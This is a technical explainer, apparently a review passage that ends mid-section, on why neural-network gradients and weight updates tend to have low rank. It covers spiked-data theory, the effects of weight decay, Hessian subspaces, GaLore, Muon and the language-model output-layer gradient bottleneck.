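In a linear network with one output, all the error signals are multiples of a single vector, so the gradient has rank one. In 2022 Ba and colleagues proved that the first-layer gradient of a non-linear two-layer network is also close to rank one when the network has one output and its inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. They also showed that the features from such an update can outperform methods with fixed random features.

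Real data vary much more in some directions than in others. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore study the same kind of network,

$$f(x) = \gamma\, a^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

on less regular data. The entries of $a$ are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the rows of $W$ have length one, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Each input is

$$x_i = b_i + \zeta z_i q.$$

The first part, $b_i$, is the bulk of the data, a Gaussian vector whose variance in the $k$th direction falls off as $k^{-\alpha}$. The second part is the spike, a single direction $q$ along which the data vary much more. The variable $z_i$ is standard normal, and $\zeta = n^\nu$ sets the size of the spike, where $n$ is the number of examples. The input dimension and the number of neurons grow in proportion to $n$.

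The gradient also depends on the residue $r_i$, the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes with the network's output. For the squared error, the residue is the prediction minus the label, up to a constant. The gradient over the whole dataset is

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\big(a \odot \sigma'(Wx_i)\big)\,x_i^\top.$$

The proof splits the slopes $\sigma'(Wx_i)$ into the average slope $\mu$ of each neuron plus a deviation for each example, and splits each input into bulk and spike. Multiplying out turns the sum into four terms.

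| Part of the slope | Part of the input | Name | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Bulk | Residue term | 1 |
| Average | Spike | Interpolant | 1 |
| Deviation | Spike | Data-spike term | 1 |
| Deviation | Bulk | Remainder | Can be high |

In the residue term, every neuron moves along $\sum_i r_i b_i$, the input direction in which the bulk of the data correlates with the network's current errors. In the interpolant and the data-spike term, every neuron moves along $q$. The residue term and the interpolant share the vector $a \odot \mu$, which sets how far each neuron moves. Because the three rank-one terms share these vectors, their sum has rank at most two.

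The size of the spike determines how many of these terms matter. It enters the data-spike term twice, because a larger spike makes the inputs larger along $q$ and makes the slopes vary more between examples. Relative to the natural scale of the gradient, the proven bound on the error of the rank-one approximation (the residue term plus the interpolant) scales as $n^{2\nu - 1/2}$. Adding the data-spike term gives a rank-two approximation, whose error bound scales as $n^{\nu - 1/2}$.

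The following figures assume 10,000 examples and ignore the constants in the bounds. For $\nu = 1/8$, the spike's standard deviation is about 3 times the largest in the bulk, and the bound for the rank-one approximation is 0.1. For $\nu = 3/8$, that ratio is about 32. The rank-one bound is then 10, which guarantees nothing, while the rank-two bound is about 0.32.

So the gradient is close to rank one for $\nu$ below 1/4 and close to rank two for $\nu$ between 1/4 and 1/2. Above 1/2 the spike dominates, and the gradient is usually close to rank one again, this time along $q$. For $\nu$ below 1/2, the theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, weights that are independent of the data, and bulk variances that don't fall off too fast. The weights are independent of the data only at the start of training, so in this range the proof mainly covers the first step.

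Simulations with 750 examples, 1,000 input dimensions and 1,250 neurons agree with the theorem. They used several activation functions and losses, and labels that depended on three directions in the input. The gradient had one singular value clearly larger than the rest at $\nu = 1/8$ and two at $\nu = 3/8$, so it could have fewer prominent directions than the three that determined the labels.

### What changes the leading directions

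ReLU weakens the residue term relative to the others. Its slope jumps from zero to one, so deviations from the average slope are large, which strengthens both the data-spike term and the high-rank remainder. In simulations by Sonthalia and colleagues, the residue term contributed much less with ReLU than with ELU, Swish or Softplus, which are smooth functions of a similar shape.

They also analyse three common ways of regularising a network:

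- Weight decay adds a multiple of $W$ to the gradient. A small multiple leaves the leading terms alone, but a large one drowns them all.
- Random noise on the inputs enlarges the bulk of the data. This favours the residue term and suppresses the spike. In a ReLU network whose residue term had been hidden, noise with a variance of 0.25 was enough to bring it back.
- A Jacobian penalty, which here discourages outputs that are very sensitive to the first-layer weights, adds a new term along the spike. A strong penalty hides the residue term.

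Weight decay can raise the rank of a single gradient, even though it pushes the weights towards low rank over a whole run. It adds a multiple of $W$ to the gradient, and early in training $W$ still has many sizeable singular values, so this adds many directions.

The researchers also tested the theory on two image datasets. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they estimated $\nu$ at about 0.78. The spike dominated the gradient, as the theory predicts for this value. Noise with a variance of 100 suppressed the spike and strengthened the residue term, also as predicted. For CIFAR-10, they used 512-dimensional embeddings of the images from a pretrained ResNet-18. They estimated $\nu$ at about 0.36 and $\alpha$ at about 0.6, and the residue term dominated until they applied a very strong Jacobian penalty.

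The CIFAR-10 result is weaker support than it looks. The gradient had the expected form, but the theorem guarantees that the residue term stands out from the remainder only when $\nu + \alpha/2$ is below 1/2, and here the sum is about 0.66.

The leading direction can also change during training. If $\gamma$ scales as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, the network's initial outputs are close to zero, so the residues are close to the labels with their signs reversed. In the experiments, the leading direction stayed stable at this scale but changed substantially with the residues at the larger scale $1/\sqrt{m}$. For one intermediate spike size, the leading direction switched from the residue direction to the spike partway through training. The switch was not visible in the loss, which fell smoothly.

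### Networks with several outputs

If one output gives a gradient close to rank one, we might expect $K$ outputs to give a gradient close to rank $K$. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) finds this for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and small initial weights. Small weights keep all the pre-activations near zero, where the slope of a smooth function is nearly constant. The slope matrix is then nearly rank one, and the network behaves almost like a linear one.

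ReLU changes slope at zero, so shrinking the initial weights doesn't bring the gradient closer to low rank. Xu and colleagues compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, in a network with 64 inputs, 72 neurons and 4 outputs, using initial weights of three sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The 60 smallest singular values of the first gradient shrank in proportion to the initial weights with GELU but stayed the same size with ReLU. The four largest singular values were nearly identical for both functions. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that most of the small singular values don't vanish with ReLU if the layer is wide enough.

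For smooth functions, their main theorem limits how much each step changes the first layer outside a fixed set of $2K$ input directions. The first gradient acts on $K$ of these directions, and the initial weights link up to $K$ more to the neurons that it changes. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) contains the corresponding result for deep linear networks. If the target matrix has rank $r$, the first gradient has rank at most about $r$, and learning stays within $2r$ dimensions.

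The theorem assumes that the second layer stays fixed and that the data have equal variance in every direction. Its bound also loosens as the leading directions of the gradient rotate away from where they started. Experiments beyond these assumptions trained four-layer networks on ordinary data with four classes, using the optimisers SGD, Adam or Muon. Most of the weight change still fell in the predicted subspaces, though it was less concentrated there with Adam and Muon.

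To see whether the remaining directions matter, Xu and colleagues trained networks that could not use them. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, they took four-layer networks 784 neurons wide and restricted the hidden layers to 20 dimensions. When they chose the dimensions from the first gradient, the restricted networks performed almost as well as the full ones. With 20 random dimensions, they did much worse. The restriction reduced accuracy more, by about 5 to 10 percentage points, in the classifier at the end of VGG-16, a larger image network in which they trained only that classifier. Doubling the number of dimensions recovered much of the loss. All these networks used smooth activation functions, so the results don't show that a ReLU network could do without its weaker directions.

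### Measurements in transformers

In transformers, the gradient behaves differently across weight matrices. In *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 130-million-parameter language model on web text for 25,000 steps and compared the main directions of its gradients at different points in training.

The main gradient directions settled quickly in the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and in the gate matrices, which control how much of each signal passes through an MLP block. They settled slowly or not at all in the value matrices, which carry the content that attention moves, and in the up and down matrices, which widen and narrow the signal inside an MLP block. They also settled more slowly in the middle layers than in those near the input or output.

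The weights of LLaMA-2 7B, a larger model, followed the same pattern. When the researchers applied one common threshold that removed half of all the singular values, most query matrices kept fewer than 400 of their 4,096 directions, while the up and down matrices kept far more. If low-rank gradients shape a network's neurons, the effect should be strongest in the query, key and gate matrices and weaker in the rest of the MLP block.

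However, a set of gradient directions can be stable without being small, and these comparisons don't give the rank of any single gradient. Jaiswal and colleagues also present a theorem that the gradient eventually aligns with the leading directions of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This doesn't show that the gradient has low rank, because the Hessian treats all the entries of a weight matrix as one long vector, and one of its leading directions can have full rank when folded back into a matrix.

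The argument for alignment is also incomplete. The proof sketch shows that the part of the gradient outside the leading directions shrinks, but alignment requires the part inside them to shrink more slowly. On a simple quadratic loss with small steps, the part inside shrinks faster. With curvatures of 1 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, fifty steps reduce the gradient to 0.5% of its initial size in the steep direction and about 60% in the shallow one. The measurements are therefore better evidence for alignment than the theorem.

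Other evidence on the gradient spectrum is mixed. *Subspace Networks* (2025) cites Vogels and colleagues, who observed in 2019 that the singular values of gradients fall off rapidly. Methods that save memory by projecting gradients onto a few directions rely on this. But Davis and Drusvyatskiy found well-spread singular values in the MLP blocks of NanoGPT. Singular values can fall steeply after the first few and still leave hundreds of weaker directions that together make up much of the gradient. The evidence does not support a general claim that gradients have low rank in MLP blocks, where researchers most often look for polysemantic neurons.

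### What a low-rank update can change

A low-rank update also limits how the network's activations can change. Suppose a layer takes one gradient step on a batch of inputs $x_b$ with error signals $\delta_b$. Its response to any input $x'$ then changes by

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_b \delta_b\,(x_b^\top x').$$

If $x'$ is perpendicular to every input in the batch, the response doesn't change. If the inputs span only three directions, the step changes only the response to the part of $x'$ that lies in the space they span.

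*The Global Empirical NTK* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to all the activations of a network at once. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix that converts errors into the changes a small gradient step makes, and the paper's version covers every layer and time step. The kernel is built around the matrix of inner products between the vectors that the weights multiply. If $V$ holds these vectors and the weight matrix has $n$ outputs, the rank of the kernel is at most $n$ times the rank of $V$. A layer's inputs therefore limit both its gradient and how the step can change the rest of the network.

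They measured this in a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network that had to remember a two-dimensional stimulus and reproduce it after a delay. At the start of training, three patterns of activity accounted for 95% of the variance in the core, and the full kernel was even more concentrated. During the response period, when the input was gone, the network's activity collapsed to zero. Ordinary SGD learned one of the three components of the target and then stalled.

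A second network, whose starting weights sustained its activity through the response period, learned all three components. The first network also succeeded when the researchers switched to Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales the gradient with matrices. Its architecture could therefore represent the solution, which suggests that the shape of the earlier updates had limited its learning.

How much the updates were restricted depended heavily on the starting weights and the data. In another recurrent network, stronger initial connections at first let updates produce more varied patterns over time, but concentrated the changes on fewer combinations of neurons. The researchers also checked their formula on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. This check supports the formula but doesn't by itself show that those models' updates have low rank.

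The kernel describes one step from one set of weights, and both the activations and the errors change after that step. As Hazelden and colleagues point out, a network can therefore develop high-rank representations even if every update has low rank.

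## How many directions a layer learns over a whole training run

A layer can learn many directions from updates that each contain only a few. Under plain gradient descent, the change in the weights after $t$ steps is the sum of the updates:

$$W_t - W_0 = -\eta\,(G_0 + G_1 + \dots + G_{t-1}).$$

The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so a thousand rank-one updates can produce any rank up to a thousand. The rank of the total update depends on how much the directions change from one step to the next.

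Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 100 inputs, and its updates all have rank one and the same size. Each update then pairs one input direction with one output direction. If every update uses the same pair, their sum has rank one however long training lasts. If each update uses a new input direction and a new output direction, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, every step adds one to the rank. The table gives the result after 100 steps.

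| Updates | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 along one pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 along one pair, 10 along new pairs | 11 | 1.7 | 1.001 |
| 50 along one pair, 50 along new pairs | 51 | 14 | 1.02 |
| 100 along new pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rank grows only if the input direction and the error-signal direction both change, so varying error signals are not enough if the input stays the same. In a hidden layer, the inputs change as earlier layers learn and the error signals change as later layers learn, so both directions normally rotate somewhat.

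Repetition also affects how strong each direction becomes. A direction grows in proportion to the number of steps if every update along it has the same sign, but only with the square root of that number if the signs are random. After 10,000 steps of size one, the total is 10,000 in the first case and typically around 100 in the second. The accumulated change can therefore have full rank but a low effective rank.

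The activation function seems to affect how much the directions rotate. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 4 classes, and tracked the singular directions of the weights throughout training. The middle 24 directions of the first layer hardly moved with three smooth activation functions, but moved noticeably more with ReLU and two of its variants.

The theorem by Xu and colleagues limits how far each step can leave the predicted subspace, but small steps outside it could still add up over a long run. They therefore also assume that the gradient shrinks geometrically, which keeps the total finite. They base this assumption on measurements in their simplified setting and call it quite strict for broader cases.

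### How weight decay removes old updates

Weight decay can keep the total rank low by shrinking the contribution of old updates. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, use this to derive a bound on the rank of the weights themselves. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, one step of SGD is

$$W_{t+1} = (1-2\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta G_t.$$

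Applying this rule $n$ times gives

$$W_T = (1-2\eta\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} \;-\; \eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\eta\lambda)^{j-1}\,G_{T-j}.$$

The first term is what remains of the old weights. The second is a weighted sum of the last $n$ gradients. In a fully connected layer trained with batches of $B$ examples, each gradient has rank at most $B$, so the sum has rank at most $nB$. If $n$ is large enough, the first term is negligible and the weights are close to a matrix of rank at most $nB$.

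The theorem assumes that the ratio of the weights' norms at successive steps approaches one, which Galanti and colleagues confirm in their experiments. Late in training, the weight matrix divided by its norm is then within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

$$r = \frac{m\,B\,\log(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the layer applies its weights to a single example. It equals one for a fully connected layer and is larger for convolutional layers and transformers, which reuse their weights.

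The argument depends on forgetting. *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), which explains the theorem, points out that without forgetting, low-rank updates could add up to a high rank.

At common settings, old weights shrink very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies them by 0.9999, so they take about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1%. With batches of 128 examples, those steps contain 5.9 million rank-one terms. The limit is far above the width of any ordinary layer, so it gives no information. Many software libraries define weight decay without the factor of 2, which doubles the number of steps.

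### Comparing the bound with measured ranks

Galanti and colleagues call their bound loose but point out that it doesn't grow with the layer's width, so it becomes useful once the network is wide enough. To show this, they trained a network 10,000 neurons wide with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.008. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound is about 7,100, which is less than the network's width.

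However, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 allows a large error. The researchers measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. That threshold corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in the theorem, which gives a bound of about 28,500, nearly three times the width. The bound therefore doesn't explain the ranks they measured, even in the network they chose to demonstrate the theorem.

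The measurements follow the predicted trends. In several kinds of image classifier, including ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, the average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, the batch size made little difference. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) also reports a clear effect from weight decay and a less clear one from the learning rate in a ResNet-20 with four extra layers.

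Galanti and colleagues found that each layer's singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and that the number of values in each group was mostly independent of the batch size. This suggests that the rank doesn't come from the number of recent examples, because if it did, doubling the batch size should roughly double the number of strong directions. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small values smaller, so the measured rank presumably fell because more of the small values dropped below the threshold.

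The rank also stays well below the bound in the explainer's interactive simulation, which updates a 14-by-14 matrix with one example at a time. The suggested settings for very low rank are a learning rate and weight decay of 0.1 each, which give an effective rank of 1 to 2. At those settings, the old weights take about 230 steps to shrink to 1% of their original size, while 14 rank-one updates in independent directions would be enough to give the matrix full rank. The rank stays low because the simulated updates keep using similar directions.

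The learning rate schedule also matters. The theorem assumes a constant rate, but the ResNet-18 runs lasted 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and cut the rate tenfold after epochs 60, 100 and 200. With batches of 16 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an initial rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, weight decay shrinks the starting weights to less than a hundred-millionth of their original size by epoch 60. At the lower rates it works much more slowly, shrinking the weights from epoch 60 to about 19% of their size by the end.

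In a run like this, weight decay almost completely removes the random starting weights, but the weights still reflect more than a short window of recent updates. The starting weights have full rank, so removing them makes any low rank in the accumulated updates visible in the weight matrix. This may explain much of the effect of weight decay, though the experiments don't isolate it.

In the published version of *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe the benefit of low-rank weights for test performance as noticeable but marginal.

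### When a layer's inputs form clusters

The bound would no longer depend on the number of steps if SGD with weight decay reached weights that no mini-batch could change. Each mini-batch gradient would then equal $-2\lambda W$, so the rank of a fully connected layer could be at most the batch size $B$. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) describes an earlier theorem by Galanti and Poggio with a similar limit, which depends on the batch size and the number of image patches. But the weights can only stop changing completely if every mini-batch gives the same gradient, which is unlikely with varied data.

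It is more realistic to ask only that the average gradient over the whole dataset balances the weight decay. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, start from this condition, under which

$$W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\nabla_W L,$$

where $L$ is the loss without the penalty. The weight matrix is then a multiple of the full gradient, so the two have the same rank. *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* also derives this alignment between weights and gradient.

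Suppose the activations entering a layer have collapsed to $K$ points, with one label for each point. All the examples at a point contribute the same outer product, so the gradient has at most $K$ distinct terms. The weight matrix therefore has rank at most $K$, no matter how many examples the dataset contains. An earlier version of the paper called this neural rank collapse.

Real activations only come close to collapsing. To handle this, Zangrando and colleagues divide the examples into at most $K$ clusters and average the squared distance of each example's activations and label from the centre of its cluster. They call this average, for the best possible division, the total cluster variation. For each layer, their theorem gives

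$$\text{distance of } W \text{ from rank } K \;\leq\; \frac{M}{\lambda}\times\text{total cluster variation},$$

where $M$ measures how sharply the gradient bends as the activations and labels change. The proof replaces every example by its cluster centre. Within each cluster the deviations average to zero, so the first-order errors cancel and only squared deviations remain.

To test this, the researchers trained four-layer networks on data generated from ten Gaussian clusters, one per class, and varied the spread of the clusters and the strength of the weight decay. When the spread was small enough, all the weight matrices had essentially rank ten. Stronger weight decay also brought them closer to rank ten, as the theorem predicts.

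The bound may still be very loose. With a weight decay of 0.0005, dividing by $\lambda$ multiplies the cluster variation by 2,000. $M$ also depends on the trained weights, so its size isn't known before training.

Zangrando and colleagues also prove that collapse at every hidden layer is optimal under certain constraints. One of these constraints excludes solutions whose rank is lower than the number of classes, which are the solutions that beat neural collapse in the earlier simplified model. They prove that a path of decreasing loss leads to a collapsed solution from almost any starting point that fits the data, but they don't prove that gradient descent follows this path.

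Unlike in the account by Galanti and colleagues, the gradient's rank here depends on the number of clusters in the layer's inputs, not on the batch size. The network first learns to group its inputs, and this grouping gives the gradient a low rank. This order matters for the claim about neurons, because a low gradient rank measured late in training could be a result of what the network has learned and need not have limited the learning.

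### Do networks learn in the steepest directions?

A separate line of work treats all the weights of a network as one long vector. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied the Hessian of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In a classifier with $k$ classes, about $k$ eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

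The researchers trained several image classifiers with SGD and measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the space spanned by the Hessian's top $k$ eigenvectors. They computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set. This share started small but soon rose close to one.

In networks with ten classes, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors also stayed much the same over many steps, whereas the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen mostly in a tiny subspace that changes slowly. They argued that a small step along the gradient lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's squared length. If nearly all of that length lies in the top space, a step restricted to that space should lower the loss almost as much as a full step.

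Song, Ahn and Yun tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 movie review sentences. Once the gradient had aligned with the top space, they switched to one of two modified methods. The first kept only the part of each update inside the top space, and the second removed that part. They recomputed the top space at every step.

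When updates were confined to the top space, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose over time. When the part of each update in the top space was removed, training worked as well as ordinary SGD, although this discarded most of the update. The networks were still far from fully trained at the switch, with training accuracies of about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer.

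Song and colleagues trace the alignment to noise from random mini-batches. When they switched from SGD to gradients computed on all the data, the share of the gradient in the top space quickly fell to near zero, and it recovered as soon as they switched back. Yet the two methods followed almost the same path through weight space.

They explain this with a loss that has only two weights:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2 + y^2).$$

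The loss $L$ is a narrow valley, steep along $x$ and gently sloped along $y$. The two training examples have losses $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$, which average to $L$. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and $y = 0.5$, the $\pm 100xy$ term pushes $x$ by 0.005 to one side or the other at each step, while the steep walls pull it back by a tenth of its distance from zero. These effects balance when $x$ is typically about 0.01 from zero.

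At the point $(0.01, 0.5)$, the average gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, which points almost entirely along $x$. But moving along $x$ only undoes the noise from earlier steps, and lasting progress requires moving along $y$. If updates can change only $x$, then $y$ stays at 0.5. The argument by Gur-Ari and colleagues fails because it includes the reduction in loss along the gradient but omits the increase that the noise causes in the steep direction.

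Song and colleagues also tested full-batch training with large steps, as well as momentum and Adam. Updates confined to the top space again did not lower the loss. They found that momentum and Adam strengthen the part of each update outside the top space, which may be one reason these methods work well.

Training can work in other small subspaces, despite the evidence against learning in the top Hessian space. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose subspaces using the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. Training worked within about 300 dimensions chosen from the directions in which the final weights depend least on the initial ones. It needed about 1,000 dimensions when they were chosen from the directions with the strongest dependence.

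### Why a small subspace can contain high-rank matrices

Even if training stayed in a tiny subspace of all the weights, its updates could have full rank. Suppose a network has one 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, and training can only add multiples of the identity matrix to it. The weights then move in a one-dimensional subspace, but any nonzero change has rank 1,000.

Rank-one updates can together reach every direction in a layer's weight space. In a layer with a million weights, for example, an update that changes only one weight has rank one, but a million such updates, one for each weight, span the whole million-dimensional space.

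Gur-Ari and colleagues count directions in the space of all weights, while gradient rank is the number of independent directions within one matrix. Removing ten directions from a million-dimensional space, as Song and colleagues did, barely restricts the rank of each layer's update. They did show that the largest part of a gradient can be the least useful for learning. The same may be true of the leading singular values of a layer's gradient, but they didn't test this.

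### Training with low-rank updates

Engineers sometimes limit the rank of updates deliberately to save memory. Two popular methods impose different limits, which makes them a useful test. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W_t = W_0 + B_tA_t.$$

If $B_t$ has $r$ columns, the total change has rank at most $r$, no matter how long training lasts. *Fira* (2024) notes that this reduces what the weight matrix can represent.

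GaLore, short for gradient low-rank projection, limits each update to $r$ directions, but the total change over training can span more. It finds the $r$ strongest output directions of the current gradient, keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in them, and chooses new directions after a fixed number of steps. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains that GaLore trains the full weight matrix and uses the low-rank projection only to reduce the optimiser's memory. The original paper, *GaLore* (2024), points out that if $r$ is as large as the matrix allows, the method follows ordinary training exactly, unlike LoRA.

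Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, stores two extra numbers for every weight, so training a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means storing about 50 million values, including the weights. With $r = 128$, this falls to about 18 million for GaLore and 20 million for LoRA, according to formulas in *GaLore 2* (2025).

GaLore can train language models with low-rank updates. If the rank of single updates limited what a layer can learn, GaLore should perform much worse than ordinary training. *Fira* describes it as inferior because it loses the gradient information outside the chosen directions, while Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, says it matches ordinary Adam. A small drop in performance would be compatible with both descriptions.

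Thomas also measured how much GaLore's directions change in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. He compared the chosen directions before and after each refresh, at intervals of 50 steps. The distance between them was 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum, so each refresh replaced almost all the directions. Pythia-1B's layers are 2,048 units wide, so with 128 directions at a time, the accumulated change could reach full rank after 16 refreshes, or 800 steps. This is close to the last row of the table at the start, in which every update brings new directions.

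However, most of this change appears even without training. Thomas split a single batch for the smaller Pythia-160M in half and computed the 128 strongest directions from each half. The two sets were 73% of the maximum distance apart, compared with 74% across a full refresh interval. On average, about 39 of the 128 directions were the same in both halves. The count was 48 in the combined query, key and value matrix, 43 in the MLP matrix he measured and 31 in the attention output.

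The directions are unstable because the gradient's singular values don't drop sharply after the 128th. The 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, so small differences between batches can change which directions are in the top 128. The effective rank of the gradients ranged from 89 to 358 across layers and both model sizes. At most about 20 directions held half of the gradient's squared norm, but the top 128 held only 46% to 68% of the sum of the singular values.

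The remaining directions carry information as well as noise. When Thomas averaged $N$ gradients, the weak singular values shrank roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, while pure noise would shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. For a sum of 64 gradients, his measurements imply that the weak singular values grow by a factor of about 16 to 26. Pure noise would grow by a factor of 8, and a direction shared by every gradient would grow by a factor of 64. Thomas kept the weights fixed, so his measurements don't give the rank of the accumulated change in training, but they suggest that many weak directions contribute to that change.

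Thomas tried to make the directions more stable by averaging them over windows of up to 10,000 steps, but this didn't help either. The directions still moved by 84% of the maximum at each refresh, and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed with the length of the window.

LDAdam, a related method, reached a perplexity of 18.7, better than the 19.3 that GaLore reached with its best setting of the optimiser's memory. LDAdam converts the optimiser's stored averages to the new directions at each refresh. But it also saves the part of the gradient that the projection discards and adds it back later, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from restoring the discarded part.

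### Making weak directions stronger

Muon is an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. It takes the gradient, usually averaged over recent steps, with singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update. A gradient with singular values 8, 1 and 1 becomes an update with singular values 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank rises from 1.9 to 3. Muon can't add directions that the gradient lacks, so if equalising helps, the weaker directions must contain something useful.

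Davis and Drusvyatskiy, whose measurements on NanoGPT appeared earlier, derived a condition for when this should help. A large step along the gradient is risky if it changes the layer's outputs too much. When a few directions dominate the layer's inputs, an ordinary gradient step has to stay small to avoid overshooting in them. Under a simple model of the loss, the reductions that each method can guarantee have the ratio

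$$\frac{\text{guaranteed reduction with equal singular values}}{\text{guaranteed reduction with the ordinary gradient}} = \frac{\text{nuclear rank of } G}{\text{stable rank of the inputs}}.$$

If the gradient has a nuclear rank of 100 and the inputs have a stable rank of 5, equalising the gradient's singular values makes the guarantee 20 times better. The actual gain can be much smaller, because these are worst-case guarantees. If the gradient has rank one, its nuclear rank is also one and equalising offers no advantage. Muon should therefore help most in layers whose gradients are not low-rank, such as the MLP blocks of NanoGPT.

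The recurrent network described earlier learned one of three target components with SGD and all three with Shampoo, which gives some experimental support. When Shampoo uses only the current gradient, it rescales that gradient to exactly $UV^\top$. Equalising the singular values probably helped the network learn components that were too weak in the ordinary gradient, although Shampoo also differs from SGD by using past gradients.

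But a layer doesn't necessarily learn many more directions over a whole run just because each update has equal singular values. When Xu and colleagues trained with Muon, the weight changes they measured still lay mostly in the predicted subspaces.

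## Gradient compression at the output layer of language models

The output layer of the ten-class classifier described earlier can pass back all nine directions spanned by its output errors. A language model's output errors span tens of thousands of directions, but its output layer can pass back only a few thousand.

Godey and Artzi released a set of models with a March 2026 paper. In their notes to the models, *Gradient Bottleneck*, they claim that this narrow path destroys 95–99% of the gradient's length and slows training. Murugan replied in August 2026, in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, that the compression is real but the evidence doesn't show that it is harmful.

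### A wide error and a narrow path back

A language model ends with a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers, the final hidden state. The output layer, or LM head, multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. This gives $V$ scores, the logits $z = Wh$, which the softmax turns into probabilities $p$. As in the classifier, the error at the logits is $g = p - y$, with $y$ now marking the correct token, and backpropagation returns

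$$W^\top g$$

to the hidden state. This vector has only $D$ entries, so any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to all the columns of $W$ disappears.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the hidden state is a single number, and the head's weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If $h = 1$, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. If the first token is correct, the error splits into two perpendicular parts:

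$$(-0.56,\ 0.44,\ 0.06,\ 0.06) = (-0.06,\ -0.06,\ 0.06,\ 0.06) + (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The first part is a multiple of the head's only column. Gradient descent responds to it by increasing $h$, which raises the first two scores and lowers the others. Correcting the second part would require raising the first token's score above the second's. No change in $h$ can do that, because both tokens have the same weight, so none of the second part reaches the hidden state. The hidden state receives a gradient of −0.24 whether the first or the second token was correct.

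The lost and surviving parts of the error are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the error's length. The lost part has 98.6% of the error's length, and the surviving part has 16.6%. Similarly, when the lost part has 95–99% of the length, the surviving part has about 14–31%, so Murugan's figure of only 1–5% retained is too low. The 14–31% range also fits the cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the surviving gradient and the full one.

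### The older softmax bottleneck

The same narrow layer also limits what a model can express, which Yang and colleagues described in 2018 as the softmax bottleneck. The logits for every possible context form a matrix with one row per context. Each row is a hidden state multiplied by the same head, so the matrix has rank at most $D$. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank above $D+1$, the model can't match them exactly.

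This limit may matter little for the most likely tokens. Even with $D = 2$, a model can give the most likely token in each context almost exactly the right probability. If the tokens' weight vectors are different points on a circle, a hidden state pointing towards one of them gives that token the highest score. Lengthening the hidden state then raises the token's probability from $1/V$ towards one. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random head can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens.

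Several researchers have designed output layers that can express more distributions, but these layers don't remove the limit on the gradient. Any function of $D$ numbers has a derivative matrix of rank at most $D$, so backpropagation still carries the error back in at most $D$ directions.

### Why the error has nearly full rank

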